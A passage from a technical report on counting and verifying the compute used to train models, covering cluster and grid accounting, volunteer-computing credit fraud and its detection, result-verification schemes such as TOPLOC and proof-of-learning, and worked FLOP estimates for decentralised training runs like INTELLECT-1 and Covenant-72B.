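| M60 | 25,100 | 26% | 16% |
| K80 | 18,500 | 19% | 10% |
| Four others | 19,400 | 20% | 18% |
| Total | 97,300 | 100% | 100% |

The total comes to 734.7 petaFLOP/s-hours of 32-bit arithmetic, or about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This is an upper bound because it assumes every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. Still, a similar calculation would have been possible for METL with nine more columns in a spreadsheet.

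The burst worked at this scale because IceCube's jobs are independent, so losing a machine meant losing only the job on it. Cloud companies reclaimed the cheaper, interruptible machines at an average rate of 2%. That is encouraging for short jobs, but the experiment lasted three hours, so it doesn't show how often a 20-hour epoch would finish without interruption.

As the team was shutting the machines down, bugs in some cloud regions caused the providers' systems to start thousands of new ones, which staff had to find and switch off by hand. The team had already removed the waiting GPU jobs from the queues, so these machines would have added to the bill without completing any simulations. The team also knew beforehand that shutting down a machine from inside on Microsoft's system did not release it, so the customer went on paying the full rate.

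### Crediting the owner of a borrowed machine

A queue may also attribute work to the wrong institution. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany runs an HTCondor queue for the LHC grid that can send jobs to machines at other universities, including Bonn. On the grid, those jobs appear to run in Karlsruhe. Boehler, von Cube and colleagues write in *Accounting of Computing Resources with AUDITOR* that no earlier accounting system could show how much each institution lending machines in this way had contributed.

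AUDITOR uses a small program called a collector to read HTCondor's history of finished jobs, by default every 15 minutes. The collector looks up the machine's name or network address in a table that lists which institution owns it, and stores a record with the owner's name. Each record also has a unique identifier, start and stop times, and a list of components such as CPU cores, memory or GPUs, each with an optional benchmark score. A free-form section can hold anything else a site wants to record (Boehler, von Cube and colleagues, 2025, *AUDITOR*).

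Another program then sends a monthly summary for each lender to APEL, the central accounting service of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI). It also sends the month's total number of jobs, which helps reveal missing records. In 2023, the central accounts credited Bonn with 1,167,432 hours, weighted by the HEPScore23 benchmark, even though every job had come through servers in Karlsruhe. In 2024, the figure fell to 176,411 because Bonn was reorganising its computing centre.

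This depends on someone keeping the table of machine names up to date. If Bonn renamed its machines and nobody told Karlsruhe, the hours could be assigned to no owner or to the wrong one. Some jobs may also be missing from the record. EGI's *APEL Accounting for HTCondor-CE* tells administrators to configure accounting separately on each server that accepts grid jobs, so a new server can run jobs for weeks before anyone notices that it isn't reporting them.

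AUDITOR has since spread beyond borrowed machines. *HTC Accounting with AUDITOR* (Sammel, 2025) reports that, after extensive testing, the LHC grid's coordinators decided to encourage sites to adopt it as a general accounting tool.

### Reconciling two records

The best way to find such mistakes is to compare the queue's figures with a second set recorded separately. The University of Wuppertal compared AUDITOR, which takes its figures from HTCondor's job history, with PanDA, which takes them from the pilot that runs the job. *Enhancing resource integration and efficiency with COBalD/TARDIS*, a summary from the German research-computing project FIDIUM, reports that preliminary comparisons showed "a strong agreement in results", but it doesn't give the size of any difference. Wuppertal had modified the pilot's startup script to get the PanDA accounting to work, and other sites may not get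 the same agreement without similar changes.

Comparing two records is useful only if they are reasonably independent. Checking AUDITOR against HTCondor's history can reveal a fault in the collector, but if the history is wrong, AUDITOR will copy the error. A cloud bill or a supercomputing centre's ledger is a better check because it comes from a different organisation's software. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) describes how IceCube added cloud GPUs to its normal queue for two weeks, roughly doubling its GPU-hours, while a service called CloudBank managed the budget of about $58,000. Comparing the queue's job records with the cloud spending could show whether the project had paid for machines that ran no jobs.

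Suppose the university group from the opening example ran all its granted work through its own HTCondor queue. The centre's ledger says 20,000 A100-hours, but the queue's list of finished jobs adds up to only 18,300. The group matches the entries by time and machine name, and accounts for the difference like this:

| Item | A100-hours | Compute performed for this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs for this model | 17,900 | Yes |
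| Finished jobs for another model | 400 | No |
| Interrupted attempts for this model | 900 | Yes |
| Pilots waiting without a job | 700 | No |
| Unexplained | 100 | Unknown |
| Centre's ledger | 20,000 | |

The group should use 18,800 hours to calculate compute performed and mention the 100 hours it can't explain. Compute used corresponds to at most 17,900 hours. The ledger's 20,000 hours would overstate compute performed by about 6%, and 17,900 would understate it by about 5%.

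Matching individual jobs as well as totals is important because a missing job and a duplicate job of the same length cancel out in the sum, but may involve different chips or models. The LHC grid is moving towards routine checks of this kind. *Next-Generation Accounting Architecture for WLCG and EGI* (Coveney, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2026) outlines a redesign of the grid's central accounts that builds on AUDITOR, adds better support for GPUs and includes cross-checks against the experiments' own accounting systems.

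### Errors in honest records

Retries probably cause the most confusion. Suppose an epoch takes 20 hours on an A100, the program saves a checkpoint only at the end, and the owner takes the machine back after 15 hours. The job then starts again on another A100 and finishes. The two machines have worked for 35 hours, of which 20 contributed to the model. A log that keeps only the last attempt will show 20 hours. If the log has a separate entry for the first attempt and a running total on the final entry, adding the entries together will give 50. More frequent checkpoints reduce the waste. With one every four hours, the job would have lost only three hours and the total would have been 23.

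Idle pilots are harder to spot because they don't appear in a list of jobs. At the University of Freiburg, software called COBalD/TARDIS borrows machines from a large general-purpose cluster and adds them to a physics cluster. One AUDITOR collector records when each borrowed machine was available, and another records the jobs that ran on it. Subtracting the time spent running jobs from the time available gives the idle time.

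Whether to count the computing time made available or the time used by jobs depends on the purpose. Freiburg gives research groups higher priority in the queue if they have lent more computing time over the previous 14 days, measured by availability. That is fair to the lenders, but training compute should be based on the jobs.

Freiburg's setup also shows how easily compute can be counted twice. If a borrowed machine is available for ten hours and busy for nine, it appears in both sets of records, and adding them gives 19 hours. Freiburg stored the two sets in separate databases, although Boehler and colleagues note that one database could have held both. Unique identifiers don't prevent double counting, because the machine and the job have different identifiers, so each record has to be labelled as describing a machine or a job.

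The same hours can also be counted twice in a central account if both the queue's operator and the machine's owner report them. This was a risk when GridKa, the large LHC computing centre at KIT, replaced its old reporting software with AUDITOR between May and July 2024. GridKa switched its servers over at different times, and each AUDITOR installation reported only the jobs from its own server.

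The monthly job counts that Boehler and colleagues published suggest that lost records deserve as much attention as duplicates. One server reported 574,879 jobs in May through the old software. In June it reported 58,557 through the old software and 137,814 through AUDITOR, together about a third of May's total. In July it reported 395,526. The other servers handled more jobs in June, but not enough to make up the difference. The server may have been out of service for part of June, or some records may have gone missing during the changeover. HTCondor's own job history could help distinguish between these explanations, which isn't possible from the monthly counts alone.

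Clocks and month ends cause smaller errors. AUDITOR stores all times in UTC, which avoids the common mistake of using local times that make a job appear an hour too short if it runs through the night when the clocks go back. Its monthly summary covers jobs that finished in that month, so an epoch that runs from noon on 31 May to 8 a.m. on 1 June belongs entirely to June, while a ledger that splits the time at midnight will put 12 of the 20 hours in May. Both methods are valid, and the difference disappears over the length of the run, apart from its first and last days. A missing stop time is more serious. AUDITOR opens a record when a borrowed machine becomes available and completes it when the machine leaves, so if the message reporting the departure never arrives, the number of hours is unknown.

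The chip model may be missing from the records even if HTCondor had it when the job ran. Morgridge Institute's *HTCondor GPU Admin* explains that all of HTCondor's information about a machine's GPUs comes from one discovery program, and advises administrators to check that the results look sane. AUDITOR copies only the job details that the administrator has listed in its settings. A site that set up AUDITOR to account for CPU cores may therefore have years of GPU job records with no chip model. The group can sometimes recover the model from the machine's name and an old inventory, provided nobody has replaced the GPUs in the meantime.

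A processor's speed can change during a job, even if its model is recorded correctly. Sammel describes plans to slow processors down when the supply of clean electricity falls, which would change a machine's benchmark score mid-job. AUDITOR's developers want to store the times of these changes, but in September 2025 they were still looking for a good way to add them to HTCondor's job records.

### Work outside the queue

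These checks cover only jobs that went through the queue. At Freiburg, researchers can still log in to the general-purpose cluster and use their group's quota directly. Those hours appear in that cluster's accounts but not in the physics cluster's queue. Likewise, if a member of the university group rented a cloud machine for a weekend to try a different learning rate, the group's HTCondor log would not record it. Comparing the log with bills and grant ledgers can reveal such work, but only if the group knows which bills and ledgers to ask for.

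The type of training matters too. An epoch of METL fits on one machine and takes less than a day or so, so it can easily run as a single job. Large language models usually need many machines that exchange results at every training step. HTC24's *Throughput machine learning* (2024), a conference talk about training models with HTCondor, describes why it is difficult to run one training program on several machines: they may have different chips, they become available at different times, and they need a common address where they can find one another. The talk describes workarounds but predicts that performance won't compare with that of the big language-model developers.

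The queue's record is also less informative for this kind of training. If 500 machines work together for three weeks as one job, HTCondor can record the chips and the start and stop times, which is enough for a rough hardware-side count. But the program may have crashed and restarted from a checkpoint 20 times, or spent whole days waiting for a slow machine. The group needs the training program's own log of steps, tokens and restarts to find that out.

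## Checking work returned by volunteers' machines

When the training program runs on volunteers' machines, its log depends on what those machines report. A volunteer's computer may return a wrong answer because its graphics card is faulty, or because its owner wants credit for work the card never did. The project can't inspect the machine, so it has to judge the work from the results it returns.

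Scientific projects have faced this problem for decades. SETI@home began in 1999 and used home computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. Biersdorfer (2001) reported in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* that participants seemed to have tampered with fewer than 1% of its work units, apparently just to climb a public ranking. Yet David Anderson, the project's coordinator, estimated that in some months it spent half of its resources on catching cheats. Some volunteers are now paid, which makes cheating more tempting. The blog post *literature review collusion detection and prevention mechanisms within volunteer desktop grids* dates the first continuous payments to October 2013, when the cryptocurrency Gridcoin began rewarding volunteer computing.

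### How BOINC awards credit

Most volunteer projects run on BOINC, an open-source system that Anderson's team at Berkeley began developing in 2002. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counts about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs. BOINC gives volunteers credit, which he defines as an estimate of the operations their machines performed. If the estimate were accurate, a project could calculate its compute from the credit totals.

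The researcher who submits a job supplies a deadline and an estimate of how many operations the job needs. The server sends the job to a volunteer's machine, and if no result arrives by the deadline, it sends a new copy to another machine. BOINC normally checks results by replication. Two unrelated computers run the same job, and the server accepts the result if their outputs agree. If they don't, it sends out a third copy, and so on until enough results match or the job reaches a limit. The server never sends two copies of a job to the same volunteer.

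Credit is easy to set when every job does the same computation. The project times one job on a computer of known speed and grants a fixed amount for each. If a program repeats the same loop an unpredictable number of times, the project can grant a fixed amount per loop. For other programs, BOINC starts from the run time:

peak operation count = sum over processors of (run time × share of the processor used × peak FLOP/s)

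Multiplying runtime by peak FLOP/s gives the hardware-side count with utilisation set to 100%, so the result is too high, and by a different factor on each chip. Suppose a job takes 10 hours on a CPU with a peak of 20 billion FLOP/s, or 6 minutes on a GPU with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s. The peak operation count is 7.2 × 10^14 for the CPU and 3.6 × 10^15 for the GPU, which is five times as high for the same work.

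BOINC first scales the operation count for each version of the program to match the most efficient version, which in this example means dividing the GPU's count by five. It then uses each machine's past jobs to scale that machine's count to the average for the version it runs. The result is the claimed credit. (Anderson's paper inverts both ratios, which would widen the differences instead of removing them.) If several machines ran the job, BOINC averages their claims, giving less weight to outliers, and grants that amount for every valid copy. Credit still tends to exceed the true number of operations, because even the most efficient version doesn't reach peak speed.

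Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity by at least half. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many results in a row a machine has had confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates that machine's jobs only occasionally, and less often as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version of the program, since some computers are reliable on CPU jobs and unreliable on GPU jobs. Anderson writes that adaptive replication keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. However, it weakens the check on credit, because a job that runs only once has no second credit claim to average with the first.

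Credit totals fall between compute performed and compute used. They include duplicate copies and valid results that arrive after the server has accepted another copy, but they exclude results that fail the check, even if a faulty card ran for hours to produce them. An auditor can't easily separate these cases later because BOINC deletes the records of finished jobs, typically after a few days. A project that wants to account for its compute has to save those records before they are deleted.

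### Inflated claims and how projects responded

BOINC's first credit system relied on the volunteer's machine for almost everything. BOINC's older documentation gives claimed credit as CPU time multiplied by the machine's benchmark scores. A forum thread, *how claimed credit determined*, writes the formula out:

claimed credit = (a × Whetstone + (1 − a) × Dhrystone) × CPU seconds / 1,728,000

Whetstone and Dhrystone are test programs for floating-point and integer arithmetic, and *a* is the share of floating-point work in the job. A machine that reported a higher score got more credit for the same result.

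Volunteers at Rosetta@home, a project that models proteins, worked out how to find inflated credit claims. Astro (2006), in *Detecting Overclaiming hosts made easy, and the new credit system*, pointed out that many came from unofficial versions of the BOINC software. Some of these versions had numbers that BOINC had never released for that operating system, and filtering them out would remove about 75% of the unofficial versions. For the rest, Astro suggested comparing each machine's benchmark with those of standard installations on similar hardware. Using an unofficial version wasn't proof of dishonesty, since people also used them to make the software faster.

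Rosetta@home stopped basing credit on volunteers' claims. *New credit system now being tested at RALPH@home* (2006) describes the replacement, in which lab members first ran new work on a test project and used the results to set a fixed credit for each protein model. In *How to fake out the new credit system* (2006), a volunteer who had altered his claims wrote that the old system granted them, while the new one credited only the work he had completed. The fixed amounts were still averages of ordinary claims from the test runs, so inflated claims in those runs could have affected the credit for every later job.

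SETI@home tried counting operations directly. Eric Korpela of SETI@home explained, in a message that the forum user tony copied to Einstein@Home's site, that the benchmarks had greatly overstated real performance. To keep credit at its old level, the project had to multiply its operation count by about 3.5. Anyone who converted that credit back to FLOP without dividing out the multiplier would get a total about 3.5 times too high.

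The size of a credit is also unclear. Anderson defines one credit as a day's work by a CPU that scores 1 billion FLOP/s on Whetstone. If the scores in the older formula are in millions of operations per second, a CPU that scored 1,000 on both tests would have earned 50 credits a day rather than one.

BOINC's later credit system uses run time instead of CPU time, which gave volunteers another way to inflate their credit. In *CreditNew based on CPU time*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, yoyo (2021) reported that some volunteers were getting far more credit than others by making jobs run much longer than intended. After one or two jobs, they re-registered the machine as new. BOINC scales a machine's claims by its history, and a new machine has none. In the records, this would look like a series of new machines that each return one or two unusually slow jobs.

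Going back to CPU time would not have fixed the problem. Richard Haselgrove replied to yoyo that a GPU job's CPU time can be anywhere from 0% to 100% of its run time. Others wanted to ignore time altogether, because counting it rewards slow hardware. One volunteer's 2014 graphics card took 3.5 times as long as a 2019 card to finish a job.

Nicolás Alvarez argued in that discussion that no single credit scale can be fair to everyone. Suppose one project's GPU program is three times as fast as its CPU program, and another's is six times as fast. If both projects grant the same credit for a day of CPU time, and each grants the same credit for a job whether it runs on a CPU or a GPU, then a day of GPU time must earn twice as much credit at the second project as at the first. Better measurements would not remove this difference.

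In practice, the differences between projects were much larger. Korpela wrote that Universe@home gave 25 times as much credit as Rosetta@home, and that as far as he knew only SETI@home had ever counted operations. Haselgrove thought credit really mattered only when people converted it back to FLOP to report progress to other scientists, and he called the resulting figure "notably suspect". For training compute, a project should therefore calculate for itself how many operations each type of job takes, and use credit only to reward volunteers.

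### Replication and spot checks

Checking a sample is much cheaper than running everything twice. Suppose a fraction *f* of a contributor's units is false and the project recomputes *k* of them, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false unit is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of a contributor's units are false and the project rechecks 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false unit is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For a contributor who has returned 10,000 units, these rechecks add 0.6% to the work, compared with 100% for full replication.

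A 95% chance of catching a volunteer who returns false results takes about 3/*f* rechecks, where *f* is the fraction of that volunteer's units that are false. That is about 15 rechecks if 20% of the units are false, but about 300 if only 1% are. Spot checks are therefore good at finding people who cheat a lot.

Spot checks also make bad results harder to remove than replication does. Replication identifies the bad result in each job and replaces it. When a spot check catches a false result from a contributor who has returned 10,000 units, the project doesn't know which of the unchecked units are also false, so it may have to discard or repeat them all.

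The number of rechecks also depends on whether the project needs to check the pool as a whole or each volunteer. Suppose the university group in the opening example divides its volunteers' 40 million training examples into 40,000 units, so each of the 200 volunteers returns 200 on average. If the group rechecks 60 units from the whole pool and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the pool is false. This adds 0.15% to the volunteer computation. Reaching the same confidence about every volunteer would take 12,000 rechecks, or 30% extra. The pooled check is enough for a compute total, especially if volunteers supply only a small part of it. A project that pays people individually needs to check each volunteer, or use something like BOINC's adaptive replication.

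Contributors must not be able to tell which units the project will check. Philippe Golle, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told Biersdorfer about a scheme that assigns most tasks once and some twice or more, so that nobody knows when it is safe to cheat. He and Ilya Mironov also proposed hiding items called "ringers" in the data. If the returned results don't include them, the contributor didn't process the data. Anderson thought this was a way to verify that a computer had done all its work, but pointed out that it didn't guarantee a correct answer.

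The formula works only if a recheck always detects a false unit. If rechecks miss half of the false units, 60 rechecks catch a contributor with 5% false units only 78% of the time. If rechecks sometimes reject honest work, a contributor who is checked many times will eventually fail one. Both problems are serious for neural networks.

### Why neural networks are harder to recheck

Two machines can run the same training step correctly and get different numbers. A computer rounds after each floating-point operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

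A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and how the program divides the work between chips. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow because each layer of the network works on the output of the last, and each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. After enough steps, a check that required an exact match would reject almost all volunteers' results, even those computed correctly.

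BOINC offers two ways to deal with rounding differences. One, for calculations that keep these differences small, is to write a program that accepts two results if their values fall within a tolerance band. Each check requires both sets of results and a full recomputation of the job. The error rate depends on the application and the width of the band, because a band wide enough to allow for rounding differences may also accept some false results.

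Physical simulations typically magnify small differences, so checking whether results agree within a tolerance doesn't suit them. For these, BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy, in which the server sends copies of a job only to machines similar enough to produce identical results. The project can then compare results exactly, but scheduling is harder. If only one volunteer has a particular graphics card, the project has no suitable machine to check it against.

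### Fixing the order of operations

The company Gensyn avoids the rounding problem by making different chips calculate in the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that controls the order of floating-point operations on all hardware, so that machines that run the program correctly produce identical bits. The Verde system then compares the results of several providers who ran the same program on the same input. If the results differ, an arbitration procedure decides which provider is right.

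The approach comes from a cryptographic method called refereed delegation, which gives the correct answer as long as at least one provider is honest. These protocols usually narrow a dispute until the referee has to recompute only a small piece of the work. If each round halves the disputed part, narrowing a million operations to one takes about 20 rounds. The referee can therefore use a much weaker machine than the providers.

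When correct results match bit for bit, nobody has to choose a tolerance, so rounding shouldn't cause false alarms. The main drawback is that at least two providers must do the whole job, as in BOINC's basic replication. The controlled ordering adds overhead for providers, though Arun and colleagues call that overhead practical. Every provider also has to use the library, and the guarantee fails if all the providers on a job collude to return the same false result.

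### Fingerprints of intermediate values

TOPLOC, from Prime Intellect, allows for rounding differences between chips by using values that rounding hardly affects. It checks inference (running a trained model) rather than the training calculation itself. This still matters for training compute because, in reinforcement learning, a model often learns from text that contributors' machines have used it to generate.

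*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that large intermediate values in a language model are much more stable than small ones. For every 32 tokens a machine generates, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The resulting fingerprint is 258 bytes, whereas storing all the layer's values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

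A second machine checks the fingerprint by running the model over the prompt and generated text all at once, which is much faster than generating one token at a time, and comparing its own values with the encoded ones. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

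The tests used several models, two types of GPU and different software for the same calculation. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs, compared with at least 67 when the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt and at least 125 when they used a different model. TOPLOC accepted every honest run and flagged every altered one, but this is less impressive because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in these same experiments. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is encouraging, but a fair estimate of the error rate would require tests on models and chips not used in these experiments.

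Creating the fingerprint takes 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it takes 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof would be stronger in theory, but the paper reports that one such method, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds per token to create a proof. At that rate, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

Another method, SVIP, is fast but wrongly rejected 4.41% of honest results in the comparison. If these errors were independent, an honest contributor facing 60 checks would have a 93% chance of failing at least one. A project using SVIP would have to look for repeated failures before accusing anyone.

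TOPLOC has trouble detecting small changes to a model, such as slight fine-tuning. It also distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by only a narrow margin, which matters if contributors are paid by the hour, since 8-bit work can take about half the time. It can't detect a provider that generates the text with a model that needs less compute and runs the full model only over the finished text. The full model still performs roughly the usual number of operations, but in fewer hours, so a total in FLOP might be about right while the GPU-hours were badly inflated.

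### Saved training transcripts

For training itself, the most direct evidence is a record that lets someone repeat parts of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer save the model's state at intervals, the data used between those points, signatures of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test that each saved step has to pass:

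d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

Here θ_i is the saved set of parameters, x_i is the next batch of data and g is the training procedure. The verifier runs the step and measures the distance d between its result and the next saved set of parameters. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences.

Repeating every step would take as much compute as the original training, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so the verifier needs to choose a sample. If a transcript has 10,000 segments of equal length, repeating 60 takes 0.6% of the run's compute. Storage may be a bigger burden. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 1,000 copies of the parameters in 16-bit format take up 14 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's state. Companies may also be unwilling to show anyone a transcript that contains their model's parameters.

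The sample gives a 95% chance of catching a 5% forgery only if forged segments fail the test. Someone who hasn't done the training may be able to construct segments that pass, and then repeating more segments won't help. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that the method was not robust against such forgeries.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close these gaps with a "proof of training data". The trainer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, which leaves less freedom to adjust the record afterwards. Alvarez similarly advised yoyo, whose program made random choices that no second computer could repeat, to put the seed in the job.

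Choi and colleagues also developed a test based on overfitting. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can look for this effect in a saved copy of the model. Running the model on some examples takes far less compute than repeating the training on them. They report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning. This is stronger evidence than catching a few forgeries invented for the test, but it can't rule out attacks that nobody had thought of.

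### Correct results, useful results and compute

A check may establish that a result is correct, that it is useful, or that a machine spent a certain amount of compute on it. These can come apart in almost any combination:

| What happened | Correct? | Useful? | Claimed compute spent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer guesses the usual answer and is right | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest result arrives after the project has accepted another copy | Yes | No | Yes |
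| A faulty card runs the whole job and returns nonsense | No | No | Yes |
| A volunteer trains on half the assigned examples, and the update still improves the model | No | Yes | No |

Guessing is a problem for projects that test whether numbers are prime. Most of the numbers tested are not, so someone who always answers "not prime" will usually be right. Replication doesn't help, because an honest second machine will usually give the same answer. Anderson's solution is to make the program return extra output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation, which is much harder to guess.

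The usefulness of a volunteer's update is a weak guide to how much compute produced it. A project can test an update by measuring whether it reduces the model's errors, and this may be all it needs to build a good model. But a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model more than a large amount of poor data, so the improvement doesn't show how many examples the volunteer's machine processed.

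A correct result is better evidence that the work was done when the project has specified the whole calculation. A volunteer is unlikely to guess the exact parameters that result from 500 training steps. If they return those parameters, some machine almost certainly did the work, and the project can use the 6ND formula to calculate how many operations it took. The volunteer may have copied the result from someone else, so the project should also check that two contributors aren't claiming the same work.

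The university group should therefore apply the model-side count only to validated units in its volunteers' share. It also has to track copies, because if it sent 10% of the units to a second machine, 40 million returned examples would include only about 36.4 million different ones. It should count all 40 million as compute performed but leave the copies out of compute used.

The total will be somewhat below the compute actually performed, because it leaves out jobs that volunteers abandoned, results that failed the check because of faulty hardware, and any recomputation a card did to save memory. Volunteers could report this extra work, but the group would have no returned result to check it against. To confirm it, the group would need evidence from the hardware, such as usage receipts signed by the chip.

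## Counting compute in language models trained over the internet

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, and typical internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years if each machine could upload 60 megabits per second. Low-communication training avoids the problem by letting each machine work alone for long periods. The work one machine does between two exchanges is also a convenient unit for counting compute.

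### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave it a name that stands for Distributed Low-Communication. Each round has four stages:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps.
2. Each machine subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with.
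3. The machines average these differences.
4. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

In symbols, with M machines:

Δ = (1/M) × sum over machines of (θ_shared − θ_machine)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_shared, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two machines change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.92, the same as averaging the two new values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from previous rounds into the current round. Douillard's team found that this produced a much better model than plain averaging.

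Nearly all of the compute is in the first stage, because the averaging and the outer update take only a few operations per parameter per round. A round's compute is therefore close to 6N times the total number of tokens the machines processed in that round.

The method suits separately owned machines because each one has a complete copy of the model and communicates with the others only once per round. If an owner leaves, the remaining machines can average fewer differences. A new machine downloads the current parameters and joins the next round.

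A model trained over the internet may be worse than one trained centrally with the same amount of compute. Douillard and colleagues found that eight workers matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 machines suggests that such a run would need six times the FLOP of a centralised one, though this is far beyond the tested range.

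### Mixed chips and missing machines

In the original DiLoCo, fast machines wait for slow ones at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, removes this wait. Each group of chips, or learner, trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. The syncer updates one fragment of the model at a time. It waits for a minimum number of learners, adds a short grace period if there is time to spare, and then proceeds without the rest.

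The syncer weights each learner's update by the tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. If two learners use the same batch size but one has chips half as fast, its update gets half the weight. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google mixed two generations of its TPU chips in this way without making the model worse. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. In a simulation with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its reserved time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. The same reserved chip-hours would therefore contain more than three times as much useful compute.

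Google owned all the hardware, so this was distributed rather than decentralised training, but the syncer's records would be useful for both kinds. Each learner reports how many tokens it has processed since its last update. The 6ND formula uses this count, so nobody has to look up peak speeds or guess utilisation for a mixture of chips. The learner resets the count whenever an update arrives, so the operator has to save the reports.

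Compute used becomes harder to define because a single training step can be partly used and partly wasted. When a learner misses the deadline for one fragment, the published algorithm later replaces the learner's version of that fragment with the merged one. The learner's work on that fragment is lost, but the same steps may have changed other fragments that did enter the model. This problem does not affect compute performed.

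### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in late 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) states that 30 companies and individuals lent machines with eight H100s each, and that up to 14 machines worked at once. The 6ND formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Assuming that all fourteen machines ran for the full 42 days overstates the compute. They would have provided about 113,000 H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the 36% utilisation that Jaghouar and colleagues measured in the worldwide configuration. This is more than twice the 6ND total, which is equivalent to about six machines training without a break for 42 days. The run began with only four machines, and the machines already training paused whenever a new one joined, because downloading the model took 30 to 60 minutes.

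Prime Intellect's software received the data needed for a better hardware count. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. A saved log of these signals would show how long each machine took part. Outsiders could follow the run's performance live on a public dashboard.

The model-side total also leaves out some work. When four of the 12 machines in use disappeared at the same time, the team went back to a checkpoint and lost some completed work. After the main training, the team also trained 16 trial versions on a further 1 to 3.3 billion tokens each, which adds at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 5%, to the total.

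Another company, Nous Research, runs a network called Psyche. Only approved participants could help train its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. Psyche uses an optimiser that sends the most important changes first and saves small ones until they add up, so the machines can exchange updates after every step. *Decentralized LLM Training on GPU Cloud* (Mitrasish, 2026), a guide from a company that sells GPU time, describes Psyche as coordinated through the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

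*Covenant-72B* lists 1.2 trillion tokens for Consilience, which implies 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. In the same paper's tests, Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with about a fifth of the compute, which shows that total compute can be a poor predictor of performance. The Covenant team was testing a competitor's model from an unfinished project, so the result is weak evidence of what Psyche can eventually achieve.

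### Covenant-72B: a worked count

Covenant-72B used a variant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. In each round, participants trained for 30 steps and then uploaded a heavily compressed update. A program called a validator scored the updates and chose up to 20 of them for the shared model. The run used the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate participants.

The model has 72,747,327,488 parameters, and the Covenant team reports about 1.1 trillion training tokens. The formula gives:

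6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing 4.8 × 10^23 by 6N necessarily gives 1.1 trillion tokens again. This confirms that the two figures are consistent, but not that either is right.

The training settings provide a better check. In each round, a participant took 30 steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 11.8 million tokens. There were 6,190 rounds, with an average of 16.9 accepted updates per round. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the reported total of 1.1 trillion. To match that total, the average would have to be about 15.1 updates per round.

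The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, but it does say that participants sometimes received overlapping data. The 1.1 trillion could therefore be the size of the dataset, while the larger figure counts repeated passages each time they were used. A compute estimate should include those repeats. Alternatively, some participants may have used smaller batches, in which case the lower total would be closer to the truth.

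| Basis of the count | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reported token total | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| 16.9 accepted updates per round | 1.23 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| 24.4 submitted updates per round | 1.78 trillion | 7.8 × 10^23 |

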